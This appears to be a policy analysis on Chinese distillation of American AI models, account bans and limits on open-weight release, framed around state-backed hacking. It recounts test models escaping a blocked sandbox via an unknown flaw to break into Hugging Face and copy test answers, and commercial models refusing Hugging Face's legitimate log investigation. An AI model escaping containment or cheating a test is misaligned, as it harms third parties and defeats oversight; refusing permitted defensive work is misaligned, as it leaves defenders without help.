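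It also says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been on sale for only a few weeks when Kimi K3 came out in July, so Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Anthropic had a strong incentive to report such a case, but the only developer it describes as targeting Fable is Z.ai.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which wrote the story.

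Some of the evidence for distillation comes from China. Cheung reports that a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed several models' instructions about their identity. Qwen-Max's responses then identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. Models can pick up such phrases from ordinary web pages, so these responses are a sign of distillation but don't show its extent.

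### How much of China's progress it explains

Helen Toner heads CSET, the Georgetown centre that studied the Chinese army's AI requests. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she said that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. She called it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warned against policy that assumes their advances come only from theft. Just Security notes that the public record does not show how much any particular developer relies on distillation.

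Epoch AI has come closest to estimating how much this helps. In an essay, it guesses, with low confidence, that training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less computing power. But Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch therefore expects distillation to narrow the gap without closing it, and considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete.

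Other sceptics put more weight on the training that follows imitation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, where the hard parts are building varied tasks and reliable ways to check the results. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Lambert also thinks distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

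Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, Lambert builds open models, and Zyphra itself distils other companies' models. Part of the sceptics' case is also out of date. In February, Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but the September count for DeepSeek is about 80 times higher.

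For hacking, the general argument may understate the value of distillation. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers turned public databases of software flaws into hacking puzzles. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade solutions produced by another American company's best model. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training, and such solutions would help in that training. Nobody has published a comparison with a version trained without them, so their contribution is unknown.

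Blocking questions about hacking would not fully prevent distillation from improving a model's hacking ability. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. It has not published the size of this effect. Anthropic also warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. The loss of safeguards should matter less to hackers, since others already strip the refusals from open-weight models.

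### How many months could bans buy?

No published estimate isolates the effect of bans on distillation. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that America and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls, but it gives no separate figure for distillation. Lambert doubts that one can easily express the effect of distillation as a time gap.

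Epoch's guess about computing power allows a rough calculation. If effective computing power at the frontier (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor g each year, and distillation cuts the amount a developer needs by a factor s, the saving is worth

months = 12 × ln s ÷ ln g

If g is 10, a value chosen only for illustration, a twofold saving is worth 3.6 months and a threefold saving 5.7 months. Losing that saving would be a big loss for open-weight models, given a general lag of about four months. But this assumes that the bans stop all distillation and that developers find no substitute.

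Bans have only interrupted the collection of training data from closed models. If each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, Alibaba's peak rate comes to 30 to 75 billion tokens a day. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training, which Alibaba could have collected in 6 to 16 hours. Not all of that data would be useful, and training on some models' answers makes the new model worse. Still, a company that takes several days to find a network of accounts will often be too late to stop it from collecting enough data.

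Resellers make bans even less effective. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. SenseTime got some of its data without using accounts, by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, probably to collect such records.

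Uren expects this market to survive anything short of an outright ban on access, because students, programmers and hobbyists pay for that access and the records are a by-product. A hacker who returns to Claude through a reseller may add to those records. Failure to keep him out can then both restore his access and improve the open-weight model he might need later.

Stronger safeguards seem to have worked better than bans in one case. Z.ai first tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model, explicitly because they considered the safeguards weaker. Anthropic protected its best public model, but open-weight models may have gained nearly as much from the substitutes. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to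 the public.

In the invented example used earlier, three in ten banned operators switch to open-weight models and reach an output of 60. If bans on developers slowed the progress of those models enough to hold that output to 50, the average output of banned operators would fall by another 3 points (0.3 × 10). A military unit that had used open-weight models from the start would lose the full 10 points, although it had never been banned. Neither loss would appear in a provider's logs or on a seized server, because the stronger model would never have existed. This is the best reason to think that studies of individual hackers miss part of what enforcement achieves.

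That benefit also depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases. If Alibaba keeps its best model closed, distillation may improve a model that hackers can use only through Alibaba or its partners.

### What developers would do without access

Chinese developers would have to get their training data elsewhere if bans did cut them off. American developers pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for experts' worked solutions. China has no comparable industry, according to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026. One team told him it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor.

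He thinks Chinese companies could fix this far more easily than they could learn to build advanced chipmaking machines, so losing access would be a temporary setback. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* agrees that China has enough experts to supply the data, and says developers prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. On this view, Chinese companies that lost access would invest in domestic data suppliers, and the delay would shrink as those suppliers improved.

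This is a forecast, since no Chinese developer is known to have lost access for long. The Interconnected article also predicted that developers inside large technology groups would need distillation less, because they can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, which has plenty of such data, of running the largest distillation campaign. Alibaba may have distilled Claude because it was cheap, but the case gives some reason to doubt that developers could quickly replace Claude's answers.

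Even a temporary delay would give defenders more time to prepare. The drawback would be less warning. Anthropic learned before GLM-5.3 came out that Z.ai was training for hacking, because Z.ai's researchers were using Claude to do it. If the researchers had paid Chinese experts to solve the puzzles instead, Anthropic might not have found out until anyone could download the model.

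## The marginal-risk argument and its choice of baseline

People who defend releasing powerful open-weight models often argue that attackers can already use closed ones, while people who doubt account bans argue that attackers can already use open-weight ones. Both arguments are about marginal risk, so both depend on the baseline, which is what the person arguing assumes would happen anyway.

### Six steps applied to exploit code

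Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step way to assess marginal risk, adapted from how security specialists analyse threats. Suppose a state-backed group wants a model's help writing an exploit for a flaw in a popular browser. The maker has published a fix, but many users have not installed it yet.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attack, the attacker and the attacker's resources. Here the attacker is an experienced team with salaries, time and perhaps its own server. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers lump different attacks together as "cybersecurity", so the analysis should cover exploits for known flaws and leave the search for unknown flaws to a separate one.
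2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models. The team could write the exploit by hand, adapt free tools such as Metasploit, or ask a closed model. A state team has more of these alternatives than an amateur, so the risk it poses is already high.
3. Describe the existing defences. Browser makers send out updates and pay people who report flaws, and companies layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything. Providers of closed models add refusals and bans. The analyst has to check how well these work, because a closed model with poor safeguards is not much safer than an open one.
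4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had automated the search for flaws with an open model. For exploit code, there is now evidence of use. GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox fixes into working exploits in a test, and the state-affiliated group Grimfengxi has used DeepSeek to write exploit code. Nobody has shown how much less Grimfengxi would have achieved with a closed model that refused some requests and might have banned it.
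5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. The browser's maker could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. It could also run the same open-weight model on its own code before attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The largest ones here are whether a provider would notice the team and whether the team could open a new account after a ban.

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The low rating rested partly on a lack of known cases and on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so it needs to be reassessed for the models of late 2026. In the browser exploit example, an open model gives the team privacy and freedom from refusals, but adds less capability because the team could already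 write exploits by hand or with a closed model.

The framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, as its authors acknowledge. It also lets the analyst compare a release with the present situation or with a hypothetical one, such as a world in which the developer had offered the model only through its own service. Two careful analysts can complete all six steps and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different baselines.

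### The US government's conclusion in 2024

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its findings in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concludes that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

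NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than with smaller models or technology such as search engines. Future releases also had to add risk beyond that of the models people could already download.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act if a risk crossed a threshold. Part of the evidence would be how long open models take to match closed ones, which CAISI, another Commerce Department body, now measures. NTIA admitted that because most research examines models that are already public, the government may get the evidence for restricting a model only after anyone can download it.

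NTIA also noted that the state-affiliated hackers in OpenAI's first bans had used ChatGPT even though open models were available, which suggested that adversaries might prefer closed models. But NTIA described American open models at the time as less powerful than closed ones, so the hackers' choice in 2024 is weak evidence about what they would choose now that open-weight models are much better.

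The Trump administration has not restricted American open weights either. In August 2026 it gave AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing of models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities. Open-weight models could come under review later if their capabilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026). The same month, the White House published a list of 15 critical technologies that leaves out open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026).

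Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights. If the only aim were to prevent misuse, it would make more sense to exempt closed models instead. The exemption adds little risk as long as American open-weight models stay well behind the frontier. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) found in a joint report that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. The committees want to change that, and if they succeed, the gap in testing will matter more.

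### Why each measure looks weak without the other

Suppose a government could limit open release by stopping developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. The table gives invented scores for the harm that state-backed operators do with AI, with and without such limits and account bans.

| | No limits on open release | Limits on open release |
|---|---|---|
| No account bans | 100 | 95 |
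| Account bans | 80 | 40 |

A critic of bans who takes open release for granted finds that bans lower harm by 20, from 100 to 80. If open release were limited, the same bans would lower harm by 55, from 95 to 40. A defender of open release who treats closed models as freely available finds that limits on open release would lower harm by only 5, from 100 to 95. If bans were in place, the same limits would lower harm by 40, from 80 to 40.

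Both have done the arithmetic correctly. But if both win their argument, nobody restricts anything and harm stays at 100, even though the two measures together would reduce it to 40.

The scores follow this pattern because operators can replace one kind of model with the other. Closing one route helps little while a good substitute is open, but closing both helps a great deal. Bans alone remove 20 points and limits alone remove 5, which adds up to 25. Together they remove 60, so 35 of those points depend on having both.

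One possible baseline is the current situation, in which companies ban accounts and developers can mostly publish what they like. This resembles the cell with a score of 80. From there, ending the bans would add 20 points of harm, and adding limits would remove 40. A defender of open release who assumes that nobody polices closed models therefore understates the case for limits. An AI company that credits its present bans with preventing 55 points of harm overstates the case for them, because that figure requires limits that do not exist.

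One could also split the credit by averaging each measure's two values, which gives 37.5 for bans and 22.5 for limits. These averages add up to 60, but they don't correspond to any decision that someone has to make. The relevant figure is 20 for a provider deciding whether to keep banning accounts and 60 for a government planning both measures at once.

Police have faced a similar problem with criminal software. After an international operation shut down several malware services, criminals moved to a rival, Rhadamanthys, which stole passwords and other data. Police took down Rhadamanthys too in November 2025. According to the security firm Proofpoint, cited by Risky Biz, newer alternatives existed, but Rhadamanthys customers still needed time and effort to rebuild their methods. These were criminals, not state-backed operators, but the case shows why the value of closing one service depends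 on which alternatives remain available.

How much limits on open release would add also depends on how many banned operators return to closed models. In the invented example used earlier, a ban lowers average output from 100 to 64, and three in ten banned operators switch to open weights. If limits left them no useful open-weight model and they stopped using AI, half of all banned operators would still regain access and reach 80, while the other half would fall to 30. Average output would then be

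0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55

Limits on open release would add only 9 points to the effect of the ban. In the version where one in ten operators regain access and eight in ten switch to a nearly equal open-weight model, the ban alone lowers output to 87. Adding the limits would lower it to 35 (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30), a further 52 points. Both increases are upper bounds, since some operators who could not switch would try harder to get a new account. A government that wants the limits to work against banned operators therefore also needs providers to keep those operators out.

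The low-skilled hacker described by Risky Biz met almost no refusals from Claude and GPT models. He lived in Ethiopia and had no known link to a state. The newsletter's author, Tom Uren, judges that the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on defence. The case shows that restricting only closed models or only open-weight models would not have stopped this hacker. To show that doing both would also fail, Uren would need evidence that providers cannot enforce their rules better.

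### When the two measures would be independent

Two measures are independent if each removes the same amount of harm whether or not the other is in force. With the scores above, bans would always remove 20 points and limits would always remove 5, so the two together would leave 75.

If operators never switched between open and closed models, the value of each policy would not depend on the baseline, and both sides could stop arguing about which baseline to use. A military laboratory that retrains a model on secret documents cannot use ChatGPT, so bans do not affect it. Limits on open release would not affect a propagandist who has only ever used ChatGPT and would go back to writing by hand without it.

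Account bans and limits on open release can also overlap. The consultant who worked for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform and a local model to run it. If a similar project needed both models, a ban would stop it, and limits on open release would then prevent no additional harm from that project.

The next table keeps the invented scores of 80 for bans alone and 95 for limits alone, and changes only the score for both together.

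| How operators use the two kinds of model | Harm with both measures | Value of bans, without and with limits | Value of limits, without and with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace one with the other | 40 | 20, then 55 | 5, then 40 |
| They use only one and never switch | 75 | 20, then 20 | 5, then 5 |
| They need both for the same project | 80 | 20, then 15 | 5, then 0 |

State-backed operators include people in all three situations. Hackers are probably closest to the first row, because many kinds of model can write their code. The Chinese army's projects with secret data belong mostly in the second. Nobody knows the proportions, or therefore the size of the extra effect. Anyone who claims that bans push operators to open weights has to place those operators in the first row. If that claim is right, it is also an argument for limiting open release, a conclusion many people who make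 the claim would not welcome.

### Many small increments

NTIA's third condition compares each new open-weight model with those already available. That makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little if people can already download an equally good one. But if the same test is applied to every release in turn, the releases it allows can together increase risk by a large amount.

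If each new model raises expected harm by 3 percent over the last one, a government that objects only to increases above 5 percent will let every release pass, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. After 20 releases, expected harm is 81 percent higher than at the start (1.03²⁰ = 1.81), although nobody approved an increase of that size.

Developers can also reach the same result by releasing models at the same time. If five of them are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would change nothing, even though withholding all five would change a lot. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can identify coordination among developers but cannot bring it about.

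NTIA saw part of the danger and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Thresholds would catch a gradual increase if they applied to what a model can do, but not if they applied only to its lead over the previous release. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argued for judging Chinese systems by "what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are". It wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

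An absolute measure has the opposite fault, because it attributes to the twentieth release harm that the first nineteen had already made possible and that withholding the twentieth would not prevent. A marginal comparison suits a developer deciding whether to release one model, but an absolute measure is better for writing a rule that covers many future models or working out how much defence a hospital needs.

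The objection also applies to bans. Closing one account rarely changes much, especially if the operator has others. But if a provider stopped banning accounts for that reason, hackers would no longer need to hide, and its service would become the easiest to misuse.

### The answer depends on the country

Limits on open release could not keep Chinese models from Chinese agencies. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, the Chinese army could still get them from the company by contract or by order. The limits might hinder a small contractor who now downloads models freely, but a ministry could supply him too. Limits therefore probably have almost no value against operators who work for China, whatever AI companies do about accounts.

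Iran and North Korea have no comparable industry, so their agencies depend on models made elsewhere. Russia is in between, with models of its own. For these three countries, it matters which government imposes the limits.

| Operators working for | Only the US limits release | Only China limits release abroad | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Keep Chinese models | Keep Chinese models | Keep Chinese models |
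| Russia | Download Chinese models | Use American or domestic open models | Use domestic models, old downloads and whatever China agrees to share |
| Iran and North Korea | Download Chinese models | Use American open models | Use old downloads and whatever China agrees to share |

American limits alone would achieve little, because the strongest open-weight models now come from China. NTIA warned in 2024 that risks would persist regardless of US action if other countries with capable developers did not also restrict release. At the time, it still considered many American open models more advanced than most closed models from other countries. China's lead since then has reduced the US government's influence over which models Iranian hackers can download.

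Copies already downloaded weaken new limits in every column. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. An Iranian unit that has already saved GLM-5.3 will keep it, and new limits would deny the unit only later improvements. The limits would do little in their first months and more later, as defenders fix the flaws that older models can find and as closed models pull ahead.

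Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. In June, a single Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every customer in the world. No directive could have done the same to GLM-5.2, because its developer is Chinese and its users have their own copies.

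Effective limits would therefore need cooperation between Washington and Beijing. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September. Both have an interest in denying hacking tools to criminals and third countries, but each would also want its own services to keep such tools.

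### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

The House committees made one of the fullest cases for action in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They cite an unnamed American developer that found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. That finding came about five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They add that anyone can strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, because its weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee also points to South Korea, where intruders breached several large banks within days in late September and early October. Public reports describe an attacker with a Chinese open-source testing tool and a DeepSeek model.

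The bank attacks are evidence that open-weight models can assist serious intrusions. They would count as evidence of displacement only if the attacker had previously lost an account on a closed model. The comparison with Mythos Preview is more alarming than Epoch AI's October estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

Another complaint is that some open-weight models have weak safeguards. An August article by CNAS (2026) cites CAISI tests in which one DeepSeek model never refused a hacking or scam request, while similar American models refused almost all of them. Weak safeguards also make hosted open-weight models more useful to attackers, because the host's customers don't have to alter the weights to avoid refusals.

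Defenders of open release reply that victims also need models that do not refuse. Their best example comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with their safety filters off and their internet access blocked. ORF Middle East, a think tank, recounts that the models used a previously unknown flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face on 16 July. They then copied the answers to the test from its database, with no state or criminal behind the attack.

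The intrusion left more than 17,000 log entries, too many for Hugging Face's security team to read quickly. The team sent them to leading commercial models, including Claude Fable 5, but the models refused. Because the entries contained functioning exploits, the models' filters treated the team's investigation as if it were an attack. Kapoor and colleagues had warned of this difficulty in 2024, noting that using a closed model to search for vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse.

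Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes the company's account, which says the model's agents reconstructed the timeline, traced which credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of days. The logs contained stolen passwords, and because Hugging Face hosted the model itself, it did not have to show them to another company.

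The case is good evidence that overly broad refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that only open weights can help them, because a closed model with lighter safeguards for approved users might also have analysed the logs. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face to join its programme for such users. But approval takes time, and nobody can predict who will need it next. Anthropic's equivalent programme covers roughly 150 organisations, and Hugging Face did not fit its categories. ORF Middle East argues that most developing countries have no access to these programmes, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to rely on public tools.

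Privacy is a harder problem with closed models, because an approved user would still have to send the logs to OpenAI or Anthropic. Some victims could accept that, but a foreign defence ministry might not.

GLM-5.2 was only about a month old when Hugging Face needed it, so a rule that delayed the publication of strong models by six months would have left the company with an older model. That model might have been good enough to read logs, since sorting evidence requires less capability than breaking into a browser. Limits on the most dangerous skills would therefore hinder defenders less than a ban on Chinese models, which would have taken away the tool that Hugging Face used.

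Uren opposes an outright American ban for similar reasons. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for security work. But he expects someone to remove the safeguards from each new release, so he does not claim that open release is safe.

Both camps include companies with money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for restrictions on open models, according to ORF Middle East, and they lose customers to cheap open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models spread the benefits of AI to more firms. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and sells the chips people need to run them. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to independent tests and to cases such as the Hugging Face breach, in which the victim had to choose a tool under pressure.

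### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In July 2026, American officials considered ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, including procurement rules and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). They had earlier looked at adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before supplying a listed firm. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that no developer had been added to the list for distillation by mid-October. Z.ai, already listed for other reasons, kept publishing weights.

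On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order for 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) notes no public sign that any agency was using DeepSeek in its operations. Two days later, China's commerce ministry condemned the order. It also protested against recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

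The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The House committees' recommendations that month included an American open-weight alternative, better tracking of which models companies run, and work with allies on lasting rules.

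These measures mostly concern which models Americans use. A Russian or Iranian hacker can still download the same weights, so the measures don't change the baseline for account bans. A strong American open-weight model would even give him another option.

The export controls China proposed on 16 October could affect him more. They cover 23 AI technologies and are partly meant to stop the misuse of systems that write malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Uren predicted in July that the Chinese government would not tolerate ever more powerful hacking tools on the open internet for long.

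But the draft leaves large gaps. AsiaOne reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

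The draft also exempts foreign use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, even when the models fall under the controls. If the final rules keep that exemption and Beijing refuses to license a strong hacking model for release, an Iranian agency could still use it through the developer's service. But the agency could no longer run the newest version on its own server, and the Chinese developer could read its prompts and close its account.
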